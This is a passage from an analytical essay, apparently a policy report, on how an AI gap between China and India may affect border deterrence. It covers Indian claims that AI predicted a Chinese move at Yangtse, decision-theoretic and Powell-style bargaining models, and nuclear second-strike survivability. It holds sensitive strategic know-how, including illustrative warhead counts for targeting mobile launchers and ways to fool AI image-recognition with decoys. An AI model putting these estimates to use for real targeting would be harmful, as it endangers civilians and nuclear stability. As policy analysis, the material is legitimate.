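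AI can forecast the weather, plan convoys and predict which trucks will break down, but it can't clear a road blocked by a landslide. The road tunnel under the Sela pass, which opened in 2024, has probably sped up reinforcements to Tawang more than any software has. Drones could eventually carry supplies past the last stretch of bad road. *MoD Seeks 2,715 Logistic Drones for Indian Army Border Operations* (Kumar, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the defence ministry asked companies for information about 2,715 drones for high-altitude borders. The ministry makes such requests well before placing any order.

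Early warning on this border is most useful when it comes weeks ahead, because an extra fortnight would let fresh troops acclimatise. An extra minute would hardly matter. The most famous Indian claim about military AI, that it predicted a Chinese move, therefore deserves close examination.

### The prediction in Arunachal Pradesh

Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, who heads the command that manages India's nuclear weapons, made the claim in a speech at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. He spoke on 16 or 17 February 2026, since the summit opened on the 16th and Business Today posted a video of the speech, *From Maven To Gospel, AI Shifts The Frontiers Of War And Peace* (2026), on the 17th.

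The fullest written account is MyInd's *Army used AI to predict and stop Chinese move along LAC* (2026). General Rana said that when he commanded a corps in Arunachal Pradesh, a cheap, locally developed AI system detected signs of a Chinese build-up in a disputed area. "Finally, we were able to predict the timing of their move," he said. He called the move unprecedented and said the warning let the army position its troops well and avoid casualties.

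He did not name the place or date. Joshi identifies the episode as the Yangtse clash of 9 December 2022, which is almost certainly right. General Rana commanded the corps responsible for Yangtse that month, and The Week's account of the clash quotes similar remarks he made at a later seminar in Delhi.

The software supposedly predicted when Chinese troops would come. General Rana did not disclose the forecast, its lead time, its accuracy or the data behind it. The data could plausibly have included satellite images, radio intercepts and records of earlier patrols.

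Indian troops could also easily see the build-up from the ridge, according to an unnamed source who told The Week that about 700 Chinese soldiers had moved up in two batches from a newly built border village. The build-up lasted nearly two months, during which the Indians used facial recognition devices to tell individual Chinese soldiers apart. Troops with only binoculars would have known that something was coming, though perhaps not on which day.

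India may also have had American help. In 2023 US News reported that the United States had given India satellite imagery and details of Chinese positions before the clash. The Defense Post, relaying that report, adds that the Americans had known of the plan for weeks. Asked about the report, White House spokesman John Kirby did not deny it but said, "No, I can't confirm that," according to Eastern Eye. Both stories could be true, since American imagery may have been among the data the Indian software used.

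The claim about casualties is too strong, at least if injuries count. The Week reports that a few Indian soldiers were slightly hurt in the clash, and that helicopters had evacuated others who felt dizzy and sick in the weeks before it.

General Rana was in command and should know what his staff used, so his corps probably had some such software and found it helpful. It is unknown whether the software predicted anything that a good intelligence officer would have missed. To settle this, the army would have to publish the original forecast, with its date, along with any forecasts that turned out wrong, because a program that predicted a Chinese move every week that autumn would also have been right in December.

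The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit* reports General Rana's claim alongside an army seminar where officers told companies that they needed AI to predict threats and help deploy troops. This is another reason for caution, because even if the tool at Yangtse worked, the army evidently still wanted something better or more widely available.

### India's bodies, budgets and plans

India set up two bodies for military AI in 2019. The Defence AI Council, which the defence minister chairs, sets policy, and the Defence AI Project Agency supports projects. The government earmarked ₹100 crore a year for the armed forces' AI projects, according to *Meeting China's Militarisation of AI* (Nanda, 2026). This annual sum is roughly 0.013% of the 2026–27 defence budget, and about what the civilian IndiaAI Mission gave Sarvam for a single project.

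The earmark doesn't show how much India spends on military AI. Some of the money may never have reached a project, and some AI is bought as part of much larger purchases. Project Sanjay, a network that combines reports from ground and air sensors, cost about ₹2,400 crore by itself. Total military budgets are also a poor measure of AI spending. Nanda quotes estimates of $336 billion for China and $92.1 billion for India in 2025.

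The Indian army has connected Sanjay to Trinetra, an AI application that gives commanders a shared picture of operations and intelligence. Shinghal also named Sama Drishti, which does a similar job, and Shakti and Akashteer, which link sensors to artillery and air defence. In February 2023 the army acquired its first offensive drone swarm, which can reportedly hit targets at least 50 km away.

Indian officers gained confidence from four days of fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, when the army used about 23 applications to build a common operating picture and used small language models to sort reports. Sahni said the same tools would go to every border, but a model trained on Pakistani signals would need Chinese data before it was much use in Tibet. The Hoover Institution (2026) calls India's performance "superficially impressive but strategically ineffectual" and finds the army still weighted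 too heavily towards Pakistan.

India's army chief has declared 2026 the year of "networking and data centricity". *Army plans rollout of AI by 2026-27* (Dutta, 2025) cites unnamed sources as saying that an army roadmap for 2026–27 covers drone swarms, real-time battlefield monitoring, combat simulations and software that summarises long reports. The army also plans control centres in its divisions to track all low-altitude drones. The army chief described these centres as nascent, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *General Dwivedi on India's Security Priorities*.

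Some plans seem to be behind schedule. In October 2025, Sahni promised a fully functional military language model within six months. According to *CLAWS–Hughes Converse 2026* (Pilania and Anthal, 2026), speakers at an army think tank's conference in July 2026 were still urging the forces to adopt Indian models for command systems. The speakers also wanted "kill webs" along the border, which are networks that connect many sensors to many weapons so that losing one link doesn't stop an attack.

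### China's intelligentised warfare

The PLA uses the term "intelligentised" warfare for war in which AI and autonomous systems are central. ThePrint's *China is preparing for a full-spectrum AI war*, an opinion article by the retired Indian general H.S. Panag from around 2022, traces the idea to China's 2019 defence white paper. Before that, the PLA had prepared for "informationised" warfare, which depends on networks, satellites and precision weapons. The PLA wants to develop both kinds together by 2027 and complete its modernisation by 2035. Panag thought a full AI-driven capability would take about two decades.

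In China, civilian companies and universities do much of the work on military AI under a policy called military-civil fusion. Researchers linked to universities have built intelligence tools on DeepSeek's models, according to Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026). These tools take in satellite imagery, intercepted signals and public information, and produce assessments and early warnings for commanders. Nanda cautions against saying that the law simply makes every Chinese AI company share its work with the PLA, because the state can pay, direct or press companies instead.

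Less is public about what the PLA uses in Tibet and Xinjiang. Satellite pictures from 2017 show large WZ-7 reconnaissance drones at Shigatse airport in Tibet. In 2020 Chinese state media publicised drones that carried hot meals to soldiers on the plateau. The next year, Indian outlets citing unnamed sources reported that the PLA had sent dozens of Sharp Claws, small tracked robots with machine guns, to Tibet. None of this shows how much the machines do without a human operator.

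The best-documented AI surveillance in the region is aimed at civilians. Police in Xinjiang use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras and phones and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its phone app in 2019 and found that it treated heavy electricity use, among other things, as suspicious. The system shows that Chinese authorities can merge data on a huge scale, but it does not show that the police share that data with the PLA's brigades on the border.

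The table below grades the evidence for each system. "Fielded" means a force has it in service, "tested" means someone has built and tried it, "announced" means a plan or request, and "asserted" means a claim without enough detail to check.

| System | Side | Grade | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinetra and Project Sanjay | India | Fielded | How well they work in the mountains |
| Signal-matching software | India | Fielded | The accuracy figure, and how much it knows about Chinese signals |
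| Border police drone platoons | India | Fielded | How much AI the drones use |
| FPV drones for high altitude | India | Tested | Flight time in winter |
| Supply drones | India | Announced | Whether India will buy them |
| Military language model | India | Announced | Whether it is in use |
| Build-up detector | India | Asserted | What "94%" measures |
| Prediction at Yangtse | India | Asserted | The forecast and its data |
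| WZ-7 drones in Tibet | China | Fielded | How many there are now, and how much AI they use |
| DeepSeek-based intelligence tools | China | Tested | Whether front-line units have them |
| Sharp Claw robots in Tibet | China | Asserted | Whether they are there at all |

India has more entries in the table than China partly because its generals talk to the press more freely, so the table does not reliably show which army is ahead.

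### Why better laboratories don't make a better-informed army

The gap between India and China in building AI explains little about these systems. Checking images takes one good chip, and China's intelligence tools use a model whose weights India can download, though India might not want to trust that model with secrets. In NDTV's *AI Already Reshaping India's Wars* (2026), General Rana recommends deploying small AI systems at ground level now instead of waiting for large ones to mature.

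In their conference report, Pilania and Anthal call computing India's "binding constraint", ahead of talent, money or data, but also conclude that the harder problems are realistic operational data, places to test systems, and coordination between the forces, laboratories and companies. These claims contradict each other as general diagnoses, but they could both be right about different systems. India does need more chips to train models like China's best, but training a detector to recognise PLA tents under snow requires photographs of them.

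The IndiaAI Mission has idle GPUs, which also makes a general shortage of computing power unlikely. The army may still lack secure computers of its own, since it can't put classified images on a commercial cloud.

Purchasing and organisation matter more. Joshi blames slow procurement, rivalry between the services and a culture that avoids risk. China put its forces facing India under a single theatre command in 2016, while India still divides the job among several army and air force commands. India's chief of defence staff submitted a plan for joint commands to the defence minister in April 2026, according to a Tribune headline in *Newspaper Clippings* (2026), a collection by India's defence research agency, DRDO. Joint commands wouldn't make the data compatible by themselves, but a single commander could order everyone to share it.

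The strongest language models are better than small ones at reading the many reports in several languages that an army has to read, and at finding flaws in an opponent's software. China's lead in building AI could therefore matter more in intelligence offices and cyber units than at mountain posts.

The PLA shares many of India's problems. The Takshashila Institution finds a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and what people expect it to deploy. Chinese military writers often treat AI as a shortcut that makes up for a lack of combat experience. This view may hide weaknesses in training, campaign planning and joint operations. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles by defence experts and found that many of the experts worried about poor data, unreliable networks, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI.

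The PLA has also struggled to organise its networks. In 2015 it created a Strategic Support Force to run its space, cyber and electronic warfare, but it broke the force up in 2024 and put a new Information Support Force in charge of networks. China hasn't fought a war since its border clashes with Vietnam ended around 1990, so the PLA has less recent fighting to learn from than India's military does. Outsiders don't know how well the PLA's software would work in a Himalayan winter, and the PLA may not know either.

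## How an AI gap could affect conventional deterrence on the border

Even untested software can affect deterrence, because a government decides whether to attack based on what it expects its forces to achieve. China's lead in AI could raise its expectations of its forces a lot or hardly at all, and it could also give China less reason to fight. The military adoption gap matters more here than the other gap.

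### Three claims and what they predict

People who think the gap is stabilising can argue that if China is clearly stronger, India won't challenge it and China won't need to fight. Better surveillance would also make Chinese commanders less afraid of a surprise Indian move, and so less likely to seize ground as a precaution. If this argument is right, crises should become rarer and shorter as China's lead grows, and China should feel able to withdraw some of its troops.

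The opposite claim is that the gap encourages Chinese provocations, because China will attempt more if it expects to win. If so, Chinese moves should become bolder or more frequent as new systems enter service, especially where those systems help most, and China should increasingly send machines in ahead of soldiers.

If the AI gap is irrelevant, when and where crises occur should still depend on things such as roads, patrol routes, maps, weather and politics. A big advance in Chinese AI should make no visible difference on the border.

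### Hooda's argument

*From Mountains to Microchips* (2023) makes the most careful case for worrying about an AI gap. Its author, Deependra Singh Hooda, is a retired Indian general who once led the army command responsible for Ladakh. He starts from the observation that India deters China by denial.

China holds back from a major attack on the border because it fears it would fail to win decisively, given the geography and India's conventional strength. The Himalayan watershed runs along much of the Line of Actual Control, and the PLA would find it extremely hard to launch a major operation across it. India also has a powerful army on the line, and its air force can take off from the plains, while Chinese pilots have to take off in thin air. The Chinese navy can't yet seriously challenge India's in the Indian Ocean.

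Hooda thinks technology could help China overcome both obstacles, and lists hypersonic missiles, unmanned systems, electronic warfare, quantum technology and tools for manipulating people's beliefs. Missiles and drones can fly over mountains that block truck convoys. In 2022, China launched a semi-autonomous ship that can reportedly coordinate up to 50 unmanned aircraft, boats and submersibles. Similar vessels might eventually make up for the Chinese navy's weaknesses far from home.

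If Chinese leaders believed, even wrongly, that they had a decisive edge, they might try for a quick victory or continue "salami-slicing", taking disputed land in pieces too small for India to fight a war over. Hooda points to commentaries in which China's Global Times boasted that India would suffer worse losses than in 1962. Some of this boasting is meant for Chinese readers, but he warns that misjudging the military balance encourages governments to take risks.

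He adds that AI and autonomous weapons make the use of force more likely because they reduce casualties. Once a crisis began, machines making their own decisions could escalate it quickly, and deepfakes could make it hard for either government to tell what the other intended.

Hooda concludes that deterrence weakens if the technology gap greatly widens the gap in military power, but he accepts that the same technologies can also strengthen deterrence. AI surveillance gives a defender more warning, and drones and cyber operations give a weaker country affordable ways to hurt a stronger one. He also stresses that having a technology is different from adopting it, which takes money, reorganisation and officers willing to change how they work. His argument is therefore about the gap in adoption, and it covers much more than AI.

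The step about casualties is the weakest. Losing machines instead of soldiers makes a fight easier to start, but also easier to stop. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the deaths it would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. India faced a much harder choice after 20 of its soldiers were killed at Galwan. More robots on the border might therefore mean more incidents, with fewer of them becoming crises. According to Shiv Nadar University's *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, the PLA has already embedded ground robots in its formations there, but the face-offs reported in 2026 were between people.

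### When an attack would pay

A simple model helps separate the parts of Hooda's argument. An attack pays if

pG − (1 − p)L − c > 0

where p is the attacker's estimate of its chance of quick success, G is the gain from success, L is the loss from failure and c is the cost in its own soldiers' lives. The zero stands for leaving things as they are. Nobody can measure these quantities for China, so all the numbers below are illustrative.

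Suppose that G is 1 and L is 3, so that failing would hurt three times as much as succeeding would help. That seems reasonable for a government that would face humiliation at home and a more hostile India. Rearranging the formula shows that an attack is worthwhile only if p is greater than (L + c)/(G + L). The attacker therefore needs a better than 80% chance of success if c is 0.2, and better than 75% if c is zero.

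Raising p from 0.4 to 0.5 therefore changes nothing. The PLA would be delighted with software that improved its odds that much, but an attack would still be a bad idea. At p = 0.78, however, cutting c from 0.2 to zero turns "do not attack" into "attack". Other values support other claims:

| What changes | Values (L = 3 throughout) | Value of attacking, before and after | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
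| Software improves China's odds a little | p rises from 0.4 to 0.5; G = 1, c = 0.2 | −1.6, then −1.2 | Irrelevant |
| Software improves China's odds a lot | p rises from 0.7 to 0.85; G = 1, c = 0.2 | −0.4, then +0.2 | Provocative |
| Machines replace Chinese soldiers | c falls from 0.2 to 0; G = 1, p = 0.78 | −0.08, then +0.12 | Provocative |
| China stops fearing an Indian surprise, so it gains less by moving first | G falls from 1 to 0.7; p = 0.8, c = 0.1 | +0.1, then −0.14 | Stabilising |

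In the third row, removing a casualty penalty (c) of 0.2 changes the decision only if the chance of success (p) is between 75% and 80%, when the attacker was nearly ready to go anyway. The effect would be larger if Beijing minded casualties much more. With c at 1, no attack would be worthwhile, and removing the penalty would lower the required chance of success to 75%. China took eight months to acknowledge its four deaths at Galwan, which suggests that casualties are politically awkward for it, though it may also have wanted to ease tensions.

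#### Small encroachments

A patrol that pushes forward a kilometre gains little if it succeeds, but it also loses little if it fails, because the soldiers can withdraw. Suppose G is 0.1, L is 0.05 and c is 0.015. The encroachment is then worth −0.005 when p is 0.4 and +0.01 when p is 0.5. The same ten-point improvement that did not change the decision on war is enough to make a small encroachment worth trying.

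There is good reason to take Hooda's warning about salami-slicing more seriously than his warning about a quick victory. A modest Chinese advantage in spotting unguarded ground, or in predicting when an Indian patrol will be late, could help China make small encroachments even if it fell far short of making an invasion attractive.

#### Doubts about the PLA

The p in the formula is the attacker's belief, which may be far from the truth. The Observer Research Foundation commentary *Schrödinger's Army* (2026) describes a PLA that prepares for short local wars and wants to seize the initiative in the first 24 to 48 hours, before outsiders can intervene. Its networked brigades and high-altitude drones suit this plan on paper, but the commentary also describes recurring problems with quality control, maintenance and making systems work together. Chinese air-defence radars performed badly in India's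 fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, and the PLA has the same types facing India across the Himalaya. Xi's purge of senior officers for corruption raises further doubts about how honestly the equipment was tested.

Doubt about whether its AI systems would work in combat can deter China from attacking. If Beijing thought its chance of success was equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, it would treat the chance as 0.7, and with c at 0.2 an attack would be worth −0.4. If a war elsewhere proved that the systems worked and the chance was 0.9, the same attack would be worth +0.4. China's lack of recent combat experience may therefore help keep the border quiet.

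Corruption could have the opposite effect. If officers hid the faults and told Xi the chance of success was 0.85 when it was really 0.6, an attack worth −0.8 would appear to be worth +0.2. An AI system could make this worse by giving leaders a confident estimate based on the same false reports.

### Surveillance and surprise

In May 2020 the PLA crossed the Line of Actual Control at several places at nearly the same time and caught India unprepared. China would have been much less likely to succeed if Indian soldiers had been waiting at each place. AI could steady the border mainly by helping both sides see a build-up early. Neither side would then gain much by striking first, or have as much reason to fear that the other will.

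The political scientist Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, provides a way to make this exact. He supposes that a state wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if the other side does, and that fighting destroys a share d of whatever is at stake. No division of the territory can then satisfy both sides if

2f(1 − d) > d

If fighting would destroy a fifth of the value, the danger begins when f exceeds 0.125. Surveillance on both sides makes f smaller.

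The same algebra can cover an AI gap, with f₁ as China's advantage from surprise and f₂ as India's. Peace is in danger when (f₁ + f₂)(1 − d) is greater than d. If d is still 0.2 and neither side can see the other well, so that each advantage is 0.15, the left side is 0.24 and peace is in danger. If both sides get good surveillance and each advantage drops to 0.05, the left side drops to 0.08, well below d.

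If only China gets surveillance, India's advantage falls to 0.05 while China's stays at 0.15. The result is 0.16, which is still safe, though much less so. But the same sensors might help China find weak points and choose when to attack. If that raised its advantage to 0.25, the result would be 0.24, as dangerous as when neither side had surveillance. One-sided surveillance doesn't always make the border less stable, but it can't be relied on to make it more stable.

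Early warning helps India more than China, because Indian troops take longer to reach the line. So if both armies improved their surveillance equally, India would probably gain more. The PLA could lose much of the benefit of its better roads if India always knew two weeks in advance that Chinese troops would use them.

A Chinese monopoly on good surveillance could also hurt India after a crisis has started. In late August 2020, Indian troops occupied the heights of the Kailash Range near Chushul, on India's side of the line. According to the Lowy Institute's *The Crisis after the Crisis*, this gave India significant leverage, and the two sides announced a disengagement plan the following February. If Chinese drones had watched the approaches every night and software had flagged the movement, the PLA might have got there first, leaving India with less to trade in the talks.

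### Acting before the balance shifts

Fear of being weaker later can also push a state to fight. Powell considers two states that divide a stream of benefits over time, and asks when the declining one will attack. State 1 is getting stronger. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each state could secure by fighting at time t, B is the total value of the benefits now and in the future, and δ, a number below one, measures how much the states care about the future. Peace breaks down if

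δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much stronger state 1 is about to become, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. When the shift is larger than the saving, state 1 can't offer enough to keep state 2 from attacking. State 1 could promise generous terms for years to come, but both states know that it will soon be strong enough to break that promise and that nobody can force it to keep it.

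If both states care a great deal about the future, the condition becomes simpler:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the rise in state 1's chance of winning a war from one period to the next. If fighting destroys a fifth of the value, Δ has to be more than 25 percentage points, which is a very large change for one period.

#### If the gap widens

India is the declining side here and might have a motive to act early, but the weaker it already is, the less it has left to lose by waiting. If China would win 80% of the time today, its chance can rise by at most 20 points, which isn't enough to meet the condition. Powell also assumes that the winner takes everything and the conflict ends, whereas both countries would survive a war in the Himalaya and be more hostile than before.

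India is therefore very unlikely to start a preventive war. But it might hurry to occupy a height or finish a road before Chinese sensors made this riskier, and China could easily mistake that for aggression. China would have reason to wait, because it could expect better terms later. This is probably the best argument for the claim that an AI gap would be stabilising, but it holds only as long as Beijing expects its lead to keep growing.

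#### If India catches up with American help

China is the declining side here and has the means to act, so this case is more worrying in principle. The United States reportedly gave India imagery before the 2022 clash at Yangtse. *The Drone Frontier* (2026), published by CENJOWS, a think tank of the Indian armed forces, reports that the United States has also sold India 31 MQ-9B drones for about $4 billion. These large aircraft can watch an area for more than a day. India signed the agreement in October 2024, and its navy is to get about half of them.

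Thirty-one drones won't improve India's chances in a war by 25 percentage points. American help is also uncertain, as India learned when it lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Most of what would strengthen India on the border, such as roads, shelters, trained soldiers and compatible data, takes years to develop. Powell's condition depends on how much power shifts from one period to the next, so the same change spread over two decades wouldn't meet it, although a very patient government might consider the total change.

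The condition would be closer to being met if Washington promised India something that would quickly neutralise much of China's missile force, then took five years to deliver it. China would know that its advantage was ending and how long it had left. Quiet deliveries in small batches would be safer than a big public announcement.

#### Ridges and passes

Another part of Powell's paper may fit the border better than either of these cases. He looks at disputes over things that are themselves sources of power, and gives a mountain pass as an example. A state that gives up such a pass is weaker in the next round of bargaining and may have to give up more. If control of the pass changes the odds sharply enough, the state will fight instead of conceding, even though both sides would be better off with a deal.

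Soldiers on a ridge can see what is behind it, which helps explain why India and China dispute uninhabited ridges. Drones might make these disputes slightly easier to settle, because an army that can see behind a ridge from the air has less need to hold it. That benefit would come from both sides having drones, and an AI gap would not add to it.

### What the record shows so far

Today's AI played no part in the deadliest border clash since 1975. Chinese troops moved into eastern Ladakh more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. If anything had improved their chances of success by then, it was construction. The Lowy Institute reports that the number of Chinese airbases, heliports and air-defence sites within reach of the Line of Actual Control more than doubled after 2017.

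Soldiers at Galwan in 2020 fought with stones, iron rods, clubs and sticks studded with nails. A 1996 agreement forbids either army to open fire near the line, and both have mostly obeyed it, even in deadly clashes. Later that year, troops on both sides fired their guns near Chushul, the first shots on the border in nearly half a century, and the Indian army relaxed its rules on using firearms. But as long as soldiers keep guns out of their clashes, neither army can use AI-guided weapons in the most likely kind of fight.

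The 2026 face-offs were about where each side could patrol. Pema Khandu, the chief minister of Arunachal Pradesh, said that China doesn't accept the boundary India uses there and that patrols from each side sometimes cross to the other. *Arunachal CM calls India-China border face-offs ‘transgression, not intrusion’* (Sultan, 2026) reports that he called the incidents "transgression, not intrusion". The Week's *Amid reports of Chinese troop activity in Arunachal, India warns Beijing* (2026) reports that India rejected China's objection to its official naming of places in the state.

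Kiren Rijiju, a minister in Modi's government, visited Maja and Taksing in August. He denied rumours that Chinese troops had advanced 60 km but acknowledged that they had become more active on the upper ridgelines. Open Magazine's *Rijiju Rejects ‘60-Km China Incursion’ Claim, Flags PLA Activity on Arunachal Ridgelines* (2026) links the tension to new Indian border roads and to the two sides' different ideas of where the line runs. Roads let patrols go further and more often, which makes encounters between them more likely even if neither government has changed its aims.

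The timing of border incidents doesn't match the progress of Chinese AI either. China's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, while the two armies disengaged at Depsang and Demchok, direct flights resumed, and Xi visited Delhi. The face-offs near Taksing began in the same month that Moonshot released Kimi K3, but there is no reason to think the two are connected, since coincidences like this are easy to find with so few events.

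The claim that an AI gap stabilises the border is no better supported than the claim that it is provocative. If a growing lead reassured China, it should have begun to reduce its troops, but both armies remained at roughly their earlier strength a year after the disengagement. The evidence so far best fits the view that the gap is irrelevant to deterrence on the border.

The record is short, though. There have been about six serious standoffs since 2013, at Depsang, Chumar, Doklam, eastern Ladakh, Yangtse and now in Arunachal Pradesh. Even if AI had a 39% chance of helping to cause each one, there would be a one in twenty chance that it helped cause none of them. Four of the six happened before 2022, when neither army could have had much useful AI on the border. That leaves two cases for judging the effects of the present gap, and none for judging a larger one.

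The attack model adds another reason for caution. China's chance of success in a war could rise from 0.4 to 0.7 without making an attack worthwhile, but at 0.85 an attack would be worthwhile. Until the threshold is reached, a quiet border is consistent with both the view that the gap is irrelevant and the view that it is provocative. The evidence suggests that the gap hasn't mattered yet, but it is a weak guide to what would happen if the PLA became far better informed than the Indian army.

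The public evidence is also thin. After the border police chief, Shatrujeet Kapur, spoke of continuing face-offs in October, unnamed sources told the news agency IANS that he was referring to routine preparedness, not a particular incident (IANS's *'No specific incident'* (2026)). If officials publicly disagree about whether a face-off is happening, outsiders are unlikely to learn what part software played in it.

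### Drones and other cheap answers

India can deter China without matching it, by keeping China's chance of success (p) low enough, or the cost of attacking (c) high enough, that an attack would leave China worse off. In the dangerous case where p is 0.78 and c is zero, an Indian defence that brought p down to 0.7 would change the value of attacking from +0.12 to −0.2. Hooda recommends this approach because he accepts that India can't invest as heavily as China. He wants India to pick technologies that cancel particular Chinese advantages and make Beijing unsure of the outcome.

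Kapur put the same idea more bluntly when he called for drones on 22 October. With drones, he said, "a small country can give a befitting contest to a bigger nation". His examples were Ukraine, where he put Russian deaths at 10,000 to 15,000 a month, and Iran's war with the United States.

The Indo-Tibetan Border Police (ITBP) has modest funding for drones. According to Business Standard's *ITBP has raised drone platoons, building bunkers along LAC, says DG* (2026), the force of about 95,000 has received ₹400 crore, of which 70%, or ₹280 crore, is for drone warfare. The government has also approved in principle a ₹4,000 crore modernisation plan, a quarter of which would go to drones and defences against them. If a drone that could cope with the altitude cost ₹500,000 (an illustrative figure), ₹280 crore would buy 5,600, about as many drones as Ukraine made each day in 2024.

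India's border police would need far fewer drones than Ukraine does. An army attacking through the Himalaya has to use a few roads and passes, and trucks stuck on a single mountain road are easy targets. Drones could therefore add to the defensive advantage India already gets from the terrain. They would also raise the attacker's casualties, which Chinese robots might otherwise reduce.

The war in Ukraine is stronger evidence that drones help a weaker country fight than that they deter an attack. Ukraine had few drones when Russia invaded in 2022, so the war does not show whether having more would have prevented the invasion. To deter China, India would have to convince Chinese planners before any war began that its drones were effective. Public exercises at high altitude in winter would probably be more convincing than speeches.

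China can buy drones too, and it makes far more of them than any other country. It also supplies most of the magnets in drone motors. Rai, a drone supplier, told DW that "high-technology warfare no longer needs high budgets alone". He has a commercial interest in this claim, but he is right about the price of a single aircraft. Pilots, spare batteries and radio links that resist jamming cost more, and the PLA has invested heavily in jamming.

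Armed drones are poorly suited to stopping small encroachments, where a modest Chinese advantage in AI is most likely to matter. If a Chinese patrol arrives with clubs and India responds with an explosive drone, India will have fired first, and China may not believe India would do this. Drones can therefore help deter a war but do little to stop another Chinese push at Taksing.

Kapur's other plans fit those confrontations better. His whole force is to take a new course, called Strike, by the end of 2027 to prepare for fights like the one at Galwan. He said a new team of commandos had already shown its skills in the current face-off. The force is also building underground shelters along the front. These need no advanced electronics and would make a surprise bombardment less effective.

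Cheaper surveillance would also help India. The Lowy Institute found that the Ladakh crisis cost China little, while India's spending on holding the mountains leaves less money for its navy. It advises India to accept more risk on the land border in return for more strength at sea. This would be easier if cameras and unarmed drones could watch some of the ground that soldiers watch now. If a drone films a Chinese patrol setting out, an Indian patrol may have time to reach the disputed spot first, and both sides' generals would have footage to review together at their next meeting.

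## Nuclear deterrence and much more capable AI

Drones and bunkers can increase China's losses in an attack, but India's last protection against a much stronger neighbour is its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. As long as India has this, there is a limit to what China can force it to accept, however good Chinese AI becomes. The AI of 2026 doesn't remove that limit, but far more capable AI might, because India's arsenal is small and an attacker who knew where it was could easily destroy much of it.

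### The two arsenals

The best public estimates are in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

| Warheads, January 2026 | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| For land-based missiles | 509 | 104 |
| For submarines | 72 | 12 |
| For aircraft | 20 | 48 |
| In store, probably for missiles not yet in service | 19 | 26 |
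| Total | 620 | 190 |

The Federation of American Scientists also put India's total at 190 warheads in September, according to Telangana Today's *India’s nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (2026). Kristensen and Korda also work on the federation's estimates, so this figure isn't independent confirmation.

Only some of India's nuclear warheads could reach China's big cities. Its two shortest-range land missiles, which have 40 warheads, can reach only Pakistan or parts of Tibet. India's main missiles against China are the Agni-II, III, IV and V, with ranges from about 2,000 to over 5,000 km. It has 48 launchers and 64 warheads for them. Its submarines carry a missile with a range of 700 km, which can't reach even Lhasa from the Bay of Bengal. The K-4, a replacement with a range of 3,500 km, should enter service around 2027.

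Both countries keep most of their warheads in storage, away from the missiles. Kristensen and Korda think China may have about 34 warheads deployed. They think India may have about 12 deployed, on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols.

### Why nuclear weapons have stayed in the background

Neither country has openly threatened the other with nuclear weapons, even after the deaths at Galwan. Both have no-first-use policies, and China built its arsenal with the United States in mind. *After the Border Clash, Will China-India Competition Go Nuclear?* (Dalton, Zhao and Gupta, 2020) adds that Chinese experts expect the mountains to keep any border war too small for nuclear threats. Neither army has adopted battlefield nuclear weapons, and both countries' missiles have enough range to be based far from the border.

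Dalton and Zhao think the risk is very low but growing, because better roads and weapons have made a large conventional war possible. But Gupta thinks the risk has hardly changed, because both governments want to confine their clashes to the border.

One danger is that many missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile with a range of over 3,000 km, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that a third of them have a nuclear role. Several of India's missiles are also dual-capable. In a conventional war, China might destroy Indian launchers, and India would have to decide whether China was trying to destroy its nuclear forces. A conventional strike of this kind wouldn't break China's no-first-use pledge, which covers only nuclear weapons.

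One recent precedent is from May 2025, when India hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and Pakistan didn't respond with nuclear weapons. But both sides took care to limit that fighting.

### Finding launchers on land

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official (not the Sameer Lalwani who testified about the border), discussed how AI might undermine a second strike. An attacker could prevent retaliation by destroying all of the other side's nuclear weapons, cutting the links between its leaders and launch crews, or shooting down whatever it fires back.

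To destroy India's land-based weapons, China would have to find launchers that move by road or rail and can hide under netting and bridges or in tunnels. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large fleet of radar satellites could watch for mobile launchers almost continuously. AI would pick the launchers out of the images and follow them from one satellite pass to the next.

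Following them is harder than spotting them once. By the time a missile lands, a launcher could be anywhere within an area of

π(vt)²

where v is its speed and t is the time since the attacker last saw it. Pimpale notes that a submarine's missile on a low, fast path needs ten minutes to cover 2,000 km. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 km/h and a nuclear warhead destroys any truck within 3 km. Even if China watches until the moment it fires, the launcher could be anywhere in 140 square kilometres, and covering that takes at least five warheads. If the last satellite passed ten minutes before firing, the area is four times as large and takes 20.

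To attack all 48 launchers, China would need 240 warheads with constant surveillance and 960 with the ten-minute gap. It has 620 and wants to keep most of them to deter the United States. These numbers are illustrative. China would need fewer warheads where launchers on mountain roads have few places to go, and far fewer if its missiles could change course in flight. But the numbers show that small gaps in surveillance can protect India a great deal.

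India's launchers are much more exposed before they leave their bases. An attacker who strikes without warning doesn't need to track a launcher parked in a known garage with its warhead in a known store. India therefore has to disperse its launchers early in a crisis, and China might see that as preparation to attack.

Chinese experts have worried about the United States using the same technology. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report on Chinese and Russian fears that the United States would learn to track their mobile launchers. The report suggested attacking the sensors, feeding the software images designed to fool it, and using deception to hide the real forces. India could use all of these methods against China. Decoy trucks are also cheap, although more capable AI would be better at telling them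 from real ones.

### How many launchers would survive

Suppose India has 50 launchers, which is close to the real number, and a first strike has a 90% chance of destroying each one. On average, five survive. If better AI raises that chance to 98%, on average one survives.

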